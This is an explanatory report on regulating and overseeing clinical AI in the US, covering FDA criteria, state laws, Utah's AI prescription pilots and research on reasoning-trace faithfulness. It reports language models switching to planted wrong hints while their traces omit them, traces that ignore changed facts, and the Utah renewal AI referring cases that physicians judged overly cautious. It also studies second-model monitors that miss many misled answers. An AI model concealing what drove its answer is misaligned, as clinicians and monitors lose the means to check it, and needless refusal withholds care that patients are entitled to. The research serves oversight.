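| Data | Met: typed symptoms and one set of vital signs | Met if the model reads a written scan report, but not if it reads the scan |
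| Medical information | Probably met if the draft relies on the record and recognised guidance | Probably met on the same condition |
| Recommendations | Met by a ranked list; a single diagnosis may qualify for enforcement discretion | Not met if the draft directs a transfer or treatment |
| Independent review | Probably met if the screen shows the basis and the clinician has time to check it | Not met, because the decision is urgent |

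The drafting function is probably outside device regulation for the sore throat, but it is a device for the suspected stroke. The FDA lists several similar products as devices, including software that raises an alarm for stroke and software that uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a patient should go to a major stroke centre. A better explanation on the screen would not change this, because the FDA's objection is that there is too little time to read it. Enforcement discretion for single recommendations would not apply either, because it requires the software to meet the other criteria.

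The provider cannot always tell these patients apart before the model runs. It could ask the nurse to check every arrival for signs of stroke and send suspected cases straight to emergency care. This would keep the obvious cases away from the model, but a stroke patient who types only "dizzy" might still reach it. A provider that advertises the system for every urgent-care patient would also struggle to argue that it intends no time-critical use.

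The provider could also split the product. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA cannot regulate an excluded function as a device merely because the same product contains a device function, although it may consider how one affects the other. The provider could therefore seek authorisation for a stroke function and leave routine drafting unregulated. However, one model working through one screen may not count as having two separate functions. Seeking authorisation for the whole system would cost more but avoid that dispute.

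### How this differs from European law

In the United States, the urgent-care system's routine function could fall outside device regulation if a clinician signs every draft and the system clearly shows the basis for it. In the EU, the system is regulated even with that signature, and its provider will have to design it for human oversight.

The American approach gives developers a reason to explain their products, because a system is more likely to need authorisation if it doesn't show the basis for its recommendations. But the developer is the first to judge whether its own explanation is adequate, and it does not have to submit that judgement to the FDA. An American hospital may therefore be the first outside organisation to check whether the oversight works.

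Other agencies may have a role, but their involvement does not replace this check. Maya Sandalow of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, explains in Federal News Network's *A lot of health AI isn't where you think it is* (2026) that different bodies may regulate the same AI depending on where it is used and the data it relies on. A hospital should ask the provider to state in writing whether each function is a device. For any function the provider considers excluded, the hospital should also ask for the reasoning under each criterion and the validation results.

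### Arguments over the looser reading

Supporters of the January changes want useful tools to reach clinicians sooner. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) quotes Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, as wanting to get "out of the way" of decision support that doctors find useful. The exclusion lowers the cost of entering the market, which matters most to small developers. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to beneficial tools and discourage investment.

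The best argument for the change on single recommendations is that when a patient has only one suitable treatment, a rule that rewards the developer for listing others may make the advice worse. This argument does not apply to products whose accuracy nobody has independently tested.

Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has been too cautious about some low-risk software, but question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses from software that developers have not properly validated. They also find it unusual that the FDA made such changes without first seeking public comment.

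Another objection is that the clinician's review may be nominal. The criterion assumes that a professional who can see the basis of a recommendation can judge it. That assumption holds reasonably well when the AI recommends the wrong drug and shows a guideline passage beside it, but much less well for omissions, which were the most common severe errors in the study by Wu and colleagues.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate these devices. They have an interest in shifting liability, but they are right that a single clinic sees too few cases to measure rare errors. Their proposal covers only devices,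 so it would not by itself help a clinic that uses excluded software.

For routine drafting, the case for the exclusion is reasonable if the developer publishes good validation results and the clinic gives its staff time to review the drafts, but the law does not guarantee that either will happen.

### Routes to market for a device

Software that fails any of the criteria is normally a device. The FDA places devices in Class I, II or III for low, moderate or high risk, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains. Many Class I devices need no review before sale. The rest have three main routes to market.

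| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket notification, known as 510(k) | A comparable device is already lawfully on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the existing one |
| De Novo request | No comparable device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | The FDA's controls can give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
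| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective |

The manufacturer also has to document the software. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) sets out the documentation the agency recommends. For the stroke function, the provider would first look for a comparable device. Existing stroke products that analyse scans may be too different from a language model that reads notes and reports. If so, the De Novo route is more likely.

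Few authorised AI devices resemble a general diagnostic assistant. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports a count of 1,430 authorisations of AI devices on the FDA's public list up to December 2025, including 331 in 2025. Radiology accounted for 76.5% of the total. The company suggests that radiology's digital images and common file standards made AI easier to introduce. The data criterion probably also increases radiology's share, because software that analyses scans cannot use the exclusion, while software that reads text sometimes can.

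A product's absence from that list does not establish its regulatory status, because the list omits software outside device regulation and the FDA says it is not comprehensive. If the provider calls a product a device, the hospital should check that the authorisation covers the hospital's planned use, as it would with a European certificate.

These rules may change. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October, but the paper does not alter the four criteria. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports on a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy that would change how responsibilities are divided between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology, and would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. The draft was open for comment until 1 December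 and has no legal force.

### State laws on clinicians and patients

States license the people who may diagnose and treat patients, and an FDA authorisation does not license software to practise medicine. State licensing laws apply whether or not the software counts as a medical device. A bill in Congress could change part of this by allowing AI to qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it (ABC News, *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs*, 2025). The bill went to a House committee in January 2025.

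States have also begun to write rules for clinical AI. Crossan (2026), in *AI Regulation*, counts more than 250 health-related AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. The bills commonly aimed to inform patients, keep clinicians accountable for AI-informed decisions, and reserve certain services for licensed professionals. Most bills never become law, so that figure is a poor guide to a clinic's present duties.

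Three laws that took effect before 2026 show how much the duties vary:

- **Texas:** Senate Bill 1188, in effect since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis within the scope of their licence. They must review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it.
- **California:** Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's clinical information that a clinic produces with generative AI. Each message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it.
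- **Illinois:** A law in effect since August 2025 reserves therapy for licensed professionals. AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that it drafts.

These laws apply in December 2026 unless the states have amended or repealed them, so a clinic should check the current text. The Trump administration has asked Congress for a single federal approach to AI, but that request does not suspend state laws.

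In Texas, the urgent-care clinic would have to tell patients whenever their clinician used the model for diagnosis, even if the clinician rejected the draft. In California, the clinic could send a follow-up message without a disclaimer if a nurse had read and reviewed it first. If the clinic sent the message automatically without that review, it would have to add the disclaimer and the contact instructions.

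## Deciding how much the system may do without a clinician

Device law largely determines who examines a system before it goes on sale, but a clinic still has to decide which tasks the system may carry out alone and which need a clinician's approval each time. The US FDA has proposed a way of sorting AI functions that helps with this decision, but has not adopted it as policy.

### The status of the FDA's paper

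The proposal is in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026. Generative AI produces new text or other content, so the term covers reasoning models. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency leaves open whether it has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the ideas would almost certainly need new legislation.

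Patients, health care providers and manufacturers sent the FDA hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Formal policy may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA's main guidance on AI devices came years after an earlier discussion paper, published in 2019. In the meantime, a hospital can use the scheme for its own planning, even for software that isn't regulated as a device.

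### The two-axis grid

The FDA's grid places each function by what it does and by how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. The first axis has four levels:

- **Non-directive information**, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
- **Action-directing information**, such as a message urging someone to seek emergency care.
- **Supervised action**, which the software takes under a clinician's supervision.
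- **Autonomous action**, such as prescribing a drug without a clinician.

The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences, and risk rises along both. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers bring such products to market, reproduces several of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low, since a mistake probably means a few more days of itching. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department and advising on a dose of long-acting insulin both rank high, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, because that drug can cause fatal bleeding.

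The grid leaves out the probability of an error, which is half of the definition of risk in ISO 14971. A model that misses one lung clot in 20 would have the same position on the grid as one that misses one in 2,000. The grid is therefore a guide to how much evidence and oversight a function needs, but whether a particular product is safe enough depends on its measured error rate.

### Disclaimers, conversations and patients

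The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. Suppose an app tells a patient at ten in the evening that she needs two more units of insulin, based on her readings, and adds that she should talk to her doctor. She has insulin at hand and can't reach a doctor at that hour, so she will probably inject the two units.

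Likewise, a label such as "for clinician review" on a draft reduces the risk only if a clinician actually reviews it.

A conversation can also shift from explaining to advising as it goes on. A patient might begin by asking what pleurisy is and, four messages later, ask whether it is safe to go home. The FDA is considering whether to assess chatbots over realistic conversations, which would catch this shift where a test of single answers would miss it.

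Functions for patients may rank higher on the consequence axis because patients often cannot tell that an answer is wrong. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that a professional can compare the answer with other clinical information. Professionals are less able to do this outside their own field, and the FDA is also asking how to handle tools that generalists use in place of specialists.

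The FDA is considering two errors that software can make when it tells people whether to seek urgent care. It can send too few people, which delays treatment, or too many, which causes unnecessary care and anxiety and eventually erodes trust. If the urgent-care tablet sent 100 of its 1,000 weekly patients to hospital and only ten needed to go, staff would soon stop trusting its warnings. The two errors still need different oversight. The tablet could reasonably show an urgent warning at once and alert a nurse, but a clinician should confirm any message that it is safe to wait.

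### What the FDA has not decided

According to Covington, the grid does not help developers work out whether a function is a device, and the FDA has not stated how much evidence it would expect for each region of the grid or how the regions relate to device Classes I, II and III. Mondaq adds that the paper mentions clinical decision support only in a footnote, so it is unclear how the paper relates to the four criteria for excluded software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to keep functions that do not meet the legal definition of a device out of the scheme.

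For anyone designing oversight, the most important gap is the lack of a clear definition of supervision. A clinician who examines the patient and one who clicks "approve" after ten seconds could both count as supervising an action. The FDA is asking how human oversight should affect the assessment of systems that carry out several steps by themselves, but has not proposed an answer.

### Licensing AI as states license clinicians

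One answer is to require a system to qualify for independence, as doctors must. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper cites both a licensure framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in JAMA in 2026 and a related proposal by Patel and Blumenthal.

*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a proposal by Patel and Blumenthal. They argue that no test before approval can cover every possible interaction with a generative system or everything it will do after launch. Medicine faces a similar problem with new doctors, because no examiner sees them handle every disease. Under the proposal, a model would pass the certification examinations that clinicians take, work under expert supervision as in a residency, and then undergo retraining and recertification. The FDA or a new national board with public and private members could grant and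 withdraw certification.

The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to evaluation that adapts this idea to device law. It would assess the finished product as configured for use, not just the underlying model.

Licensing has an advantage over a single approval because it ties independence to demonstrated skill and lets someone revoke that independence. But the comparison with doctors has an important weakness. Examiners can infer a lot from a doctor's examination because human abilities tend to go together, whereas McCoy, an expert interviewed by Medscape (2026), warns that a model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. Providers also update their models. A licence would therefore have to apply to one version for specified tasks, which makes it more like an ordinary device authorisation with compulsory monitoring. Patel works for Google, which would benefit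 from a workable route to approval, although that does not make the argument wrong.

### Keeping decisions with clinicians

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they object to what happens after those tasks. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (McDaniels, 2026) summarises their *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary.

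They argue that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer, because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Guidelines come from trials whose participants often differ from the patient being treated, who may have several illnesses or different goals. Good doctors therefore often depart from the guidelines, and "someone must answer for that deviation". A clinician who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

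The argument is persuasive for decisions with real trade-offs, such as whether a frail patient should take a blood thinner. It is much weaker for the tenth renewal of a hay fever spray, where there is little to weigh. The argument counts against careless approval as well as system autonomy. Parsons and Rodman write that accountability is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision", and a clinician who signs drafts without reading them does not meet that standard.

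In its statement on FDA oversight of generative AI, the American Medical Association (AMA) similarly calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Its own policies are stricter. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies intended to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). These include a call for regulations requiring any use of AI in health care to be physician-led (Pierce, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*).

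A rule that physicians must lead every use fits poorly with risk-based oversight, because it applies equally to a poison ivy rash and a stroke. The AMA also represents the people whose work autonomous systems would replace. Its best point is that the burden of proof falls on those systems. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI practising medicine alone would have to meet very high standards and that he did not think it could. No published trial of an autonomous prescriber has yet shown that it can.

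### The case for relaxing approval

The main argument for dropping case-by-case approval is that clinicians have limited attention. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that asking overstretched clinicians to audit every output was neither realistic nor sustainable. She still wanted clinicians involved, alongside stronger governance and continuous validation.

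Access to care is another argument for letting the system act without a clinician. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes an executive at Intermountain Health, a hospital group, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. Waiting for a clinician's signature can harm patients if they run out of a drug in the meantime.

Clinician approval adds little when clinicians rarely change the system's output and their changes rarely matter. To find out whether this is true, a clinic has to record the changes and check whether they were right. A low rate of changes by itself could mean either that the system is accurate or that clinicians have stopped checking its output.

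### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a gradual reduction in clinician approval. In January 2026, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced a 12-month pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles prescription renewals. A 2024 state law allows such pilots to run without enforcement of certain state rules, but it does not suspend federal law.

Doctronic's AI system in Utah renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* later reported 191. The system may not start or change a treatment or renew controlled drugs, and Doctronic also excluded injectable drugs.

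The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the process. The patient confirms their identity, and a chatbot asks about their prescriptions and medical history. It also checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If the chatbot finds a problem, it transfers the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service.

Published accounts disagree about how many early decisions clinicians must review. Medical Economics (2026) reported that they must review the first 250 renewal decisions in each drug class. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, reported real-time review for the first 250 patients and retrospective review for the next 1,000. The difference could be large, because if the list covered 20 drug classes, the first rule would require 5,000 reviews before the whole list was free of prior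 approval. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

In October 2026, doctors still had to approve every renewal the system proposed, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The results therefore come from supervised use.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time. The AI referred the other 28% to a clinician. Physicians agreed with 69% of these referrals and considered the rest overly cautious.

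That means about 720 recommended renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would have held back about 65 of them, and neither physician would have supported about 22. Those 22 give a rough measure of what approval adds, although nobody has reported whether renewing them would have caused harm.

These figures probably overstate the system's performance. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they were judging proposals the AI had already made, which invites automation bias. The second physician rechecked only the disagreements, so that step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Before launch, Doctronic had claimed that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). That figure covers a different task, but the gap is a reason to measure performance in the setting where the system will be used. The state has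 started an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

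The early reviews cover too few decisions to rule out rare serious errors. If clinicians review 250 decisions and find no serious error, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, since a system with that rate would make no serious errors in 250 decisions about 5% of the time. Later sampling is also a weak way to find rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong, 10,000 renewals contain about ten such errors. A 10% sample will include one of them on average, and clinicians will find it only after the patient has received the drug.

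The company's response to the results also carries a risk. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could tune the system to approve more renewals where it had been overly cautious. This would reduce delays but might let through some cases that the old settings would have referred, so the company should repeat the review after each change of this kind.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and in April called for its immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Nolla Health, the company behind the state's next prescribing pilot, met the board before receiving approval. Its app prescribes eight topical acne treatments, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

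Nolla's system can start a new treatment, which Doctronic's cannot, yet it may pose less risk because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription in advance. For the next 400, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% each month.

### Four functions in the urgent-care service

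The hypothetical service could use its model for tasks at every level of the FDA's activity axis. The consequence ratings below are judgements, and a clinic with different patients might rate the consequences differently.

| Function | Activity | Consequence of an error | Weakest defensible oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a page of general information about sprained ankles after the visit | Non-directive information | Limited | A clinician approves the sources in advance and reads a monthly sample |
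| Drafts possible diagnoses and a plan for the clinician | Action-directing information | Severe | A clinician who has examined the patient reviews every draft before any order goes out |
| Orders chest X-rays while a nurse watches the queue | Supervised action | Moderate | The nurse has the time and authority to cancel each request before the X-ray |
| Renews a steroid nasal spray for hay fever | Autonomous action | Limited | Clinicians set limits, approve an initial batch, then check regular samples |

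The information page stays at the lowest level only if the model cannot add its own advice. A clinician should write the instructions on when to come back once, and the software should copy them unchanged, because they tell the patient what to do and an error could be serious. The page should not let the patient ask follow-up questions, because the model could give advice in its answers.

The draft needs the most oversight of the four, although the model takes no action. Reviewing a sample of drafts afterwards would find a missed lung clot too late. The clinician's examination of the patient matters as much as the signature because it can reveal something the draft left out.

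For the X-rays, the clinic can let a request go ahead unless the nurse cancels it, since one unnecessary chest X-ray does little harm to most adults. The software should hold requests for children and for patients who are or may be pregnant until a clinician approves them. The nurse sees only the requests the model makes, so the clinician who later sees the patient still has to consider whether they need an X-ray the model didn't order.

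The nasal spray is the best candidate for autonomy. Clinicians could limit renewals to adults who have used the same dose before and report no new symptoms. If they approved the first 300 renewals and found no serious errors, they could be fairly confident that the true rate of such errors was below 1%, which may be acceptable for a drug that rarely causes serious harm. That rate would not be acceptable for a blood thinner, so a clinician should approve every renewal.

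If the clinic handled 60 spray renewals a week at two minutes each, ending individual approval would free two hours. Clinicians could then spend two more minutes on each of the 60 riskiest drafts. Most clinics cannot yet do this, because state law generally requires a licensed prescriber to authorise each prescription unless a waiver like Utah's applies.

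## Deciding what reasoning to show the clinician

Where a clinician must approve each draft, the clinic also has to decide what to show beside it. A reasoning trace seems an obvious choice because it looks like the basis for the answer, and United States law favours software whose basis a professional can review. Before showing the trace, the clinic needs to know whether it reflects how the model reached its answer and, separately, whether seeing it helps clinicians reject wrong answers.

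A faithful trace can still mislead. Suppose the urgent-care model ranks muscle strain first for a woman with chest pain because she lifted heavy boxes at the weekend, and the trace gives exactly that reason, but she has a clot in her lung. The clinician finds the explanation sensible and becomes more confident in the wrong diagnosis. An unfaithful trace can also help, for example by mentioning a low oxygen reading that had no effect on the model's answer but prompts the clinician to look for a clot.

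Researchers can measure faithfulness with software alone. Finding out whether a trace helps takes experiments with clinicians, which are slower and much less common.

### How researchers test faithfulness

A language model's answer comes from billions of calculations that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers therefore change something and see how the answer and the trace respond. One test plants a hint:

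1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, because the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint. If it gives only medical reasons, the test counts it as unfaithful.

In another test, researchers remove or alter a stated reason. For example, if the trace cites the patient's fever as a reason for diagnosing pneumonia, they delete the fever from the question and run the model again. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on the fever. Researchers can also edit the trace and let the model continue from the edited text.

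*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions from MedQA, a collection modelled on the United States medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. When the researchers blanked out the text quoted in one step, the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

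Wrong hints had a much larger effect. The models chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of cases but still chose the wrong answer in 80%. The other two models almost never mentioned the hint.

Both results need some caution. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that removing one step cannot show whether the step was unnecessary or whether other evidence duplicated it. For example, a patient with a cough, crackles and a shadow on the X-ray probably has pneumonia with or without a fever. In the other result, the hint was close to an instruction, and developers train these models to follow instructions.

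### Misleading statements in the record

A hospital record can contain an old misdiagnosis that staff have copied from note to note, but it won't contain a statement that the correct answer is option B. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested something closer to a copied misdiagnosis by adding one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either gave false evidence for a wrong answer or asserted that answer without evidence.

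Bare assertions misled all three models more often than false evidence did. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three, chose the planted answer 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% of the time after false evidence. It largely ignored assertions from the patient but often followed those from a medical authority, which is worrying if the assertion comes from an earlier doctor's mistaken note.

Linzmayer and Elhadad then compared the reasoning trace with the final response on 1,153 of the questions. For the two models with visible traces, 81% to 98% of traces mentioned the misleading sentence. Across all three models, only 7% to 90% of final responses mentioned it, and they left it out most often when it was a bare assertion. A clinician who sees only the response may therefore miss a clue that appears in the trace.

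The researchers also had a second AI model look for misled answers. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers, it caught 78% of the misled ones from the best trace and at most 32% from any response. If 20 of the urgent-care clinic's 1,000 weekly drafts repeated an error from the record, the second model would, at those rates, catch about 16 of them from the traces or at most about six from the responses. Either way, it would also flag 49 sound drafts.

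Those rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the second model's instructions after studying the same data. With general instructions, the second model caught 46% from the best trace and at most 18% from a response. No clinicians took part, so the result supports giving traces to monitoring software but does not show that clinicians should read them. Providers of leading commercial models generally withhold the full trace, so a hospital that wants this monitoring should ask for access before it signs a contract.

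### Accuracy and consistency as misleading signs

A model that gives the right answer may not have given its real reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested this with 150 MedQA questions and six models, including one that Google built for medicine. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question in turn and asked again.

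One question concerned a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and named five concepts. Deleting the facial features did not change its answer, but deleting the heart defect did. Three of the five concepts affected the answer, for a score of 0.60.

The average faithfulness score across all models and questions was much lower, at 0.233. Correct answers scored 0.212 and incorrect ones 0.398. The researchers asked each question ten times, and the models that repeated their answers most consistently tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.466). Agreement between models was no better a sign of faithfulness. Pairs of models gave the same answer about 81% of the time, but the concepts they named overlapped by only about 9%.

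These results do not mean that accurate models reason worse. An easy case often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a good model should keep its answer when one clue is deleted. Chance may also explain part of the pattern. The test attributes any change of answer to the deletion, but a model whose answers vary between identical runs will sometimes change its answer even if the deletion had no effect. This makes inconsistent answers look more faithful, and they are also more often wrong.

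The study shows that accuracy and consistency are poor evidence that a model's stated reasons are its real ones. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement between runs can still point to a correct diagnosis, but such agreement does not prove that the explanation gives the model's real reasons.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited questions in ways that a clinician would notice, such as reversing the severity of a condition or changing the patient's age or sex. When they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", a small Llama model still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 models with readable reasoning traces, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the trace nor the answer. Damaging the trace also left the models' accuracy almost unchanged.

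Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable, so the 72.9% is not an error rate. Two clinicians checked a sample of 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The worry is that the traces did not reflect the new facts. Most of these models were small, and the two built for reasoning differed widely, at 80% and 51%. A hospital cannot assume that either figure applies to its own product, but it can ask the provider to run the same kind of test.

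### Traces that leave something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A doctor who writes "pneumonia, given the fever and crackles" leaves out many things that influenced the diagnosis, but the note can still be true. A trace also summarizes a much larger calculation, so it has to omit something.

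To test this, they gave three small models hints on non-medical questions. The hint test labelled at least 80% of the traces unfaithful. They then replaced each of those traces with three dots. In many of the experiments, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those traces had contributed to the answer even though they never mentioned the hint.

They also generated many traces for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or computer code. Brevity therefore seems to explain only some of the omissions.

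Linzmayer and Elhadad found something similar in medicine. They took 40 traces that never mentioned the misleading sentence and copied the first part of each onto a version of the question without that sentence. As they copied more of the trace, the model moved towards the answer the sentence had suggested, so the text carried the sentence's influence without mentioning it. This experiment covered only one small model.

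Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace can omit a hint without being false. For a clinician, though, an incomplete trace can be as dangerous as an unfaithful one. If the model diagnosed muscle strain because of an old note, the clinician needs to know about the note, even if the trace omitted it only for brevity.

### How citations affected physicians

The best evidence on how seeing the support for an AI's answer affects clinicians comes from CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested it with 46 physicians from 21 countries (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). CORA searches guidelines and a textbook, checks whether the results are sufficient, and searches again if they aren't. A language model, Llama-4 Scout, then answers from the retrieved passages.

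Each physician worked through 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions in total. For each question, the physician:

1. chose an answer without help;
2. saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, and judged whether each passage supported it;
3. kept or changed the original answer.

The passages had their relevant sentences highlighted but did not show which guideline or textbook they came from. Nobody told the physicians whether CORA was right.

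After physicians saw CORA's answers, their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The results looked very different when the researchers separated right advice from wrong advice:

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to support CORA |
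|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted the right answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When a citation seemed to support the wrong advice, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had reason to trust such citations. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least one citation seemed supportive and 65.8% when none did. But apparent support also made the remaining errors much harder to catch. A passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question.

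The group in which CORA was wrong is so small that one different decision would change the 34.8% figure by more than four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 17.2% to 52.6% for that figure and 79.2% to 100% for the 92.0% figure, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers also did not assign supportive citations at random; the physicians judged for themselves how supportive the citations were, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to switch. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show how much of the gain or the harm came from the citations. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

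Earlier experiments that Chanda and colleagues cite make a causal effect more plausible. In one, image heatmaps made radiologists quicker to defer to an AI system's diagnoses, both right and wrong. In another, people without expertise reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the researchers picked the citations at random. A better test would randomly pair right and wrong advice with passages that support it, contradict it or only share its topic. It would also include a group that saw no passages.

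For now, a clinic that shows citations should expect better average decisions and some very persuasive errors. It should measure how often clinicians reject the system's wrong answers, because average accuracy can rise while that rate falls.

### Errors that readers miss

Readers of a trace might still protect patients if they noticed its flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether 800 online participants noticed flaws in AI explanations. Each person read one explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. The researchers left some explanations intact and put a single type of error into the others.

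| Explanation | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Omissions were by far the hardest to spot. Readers may assume that a missing step was too obvious to write down, whereas a contradiction gives them two statements to compare. The six AI models that Park and colleagues tested had the same weakness and found only 30% to 68% of the omissions. More specific instructions raised detection to 90%, but the checker then wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

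People who agreed with the AI's judgement were also less likely to report an error in its reasoning. The correlation was modest (−0.29), and the cause could run in either direction, since spotting an error is a good reason to disagree. The worry is that a clinician who already suspects muscle strain, and reads a trace that reaches the same conclusion, may have little reason to look for the missing question about a recent long flight.

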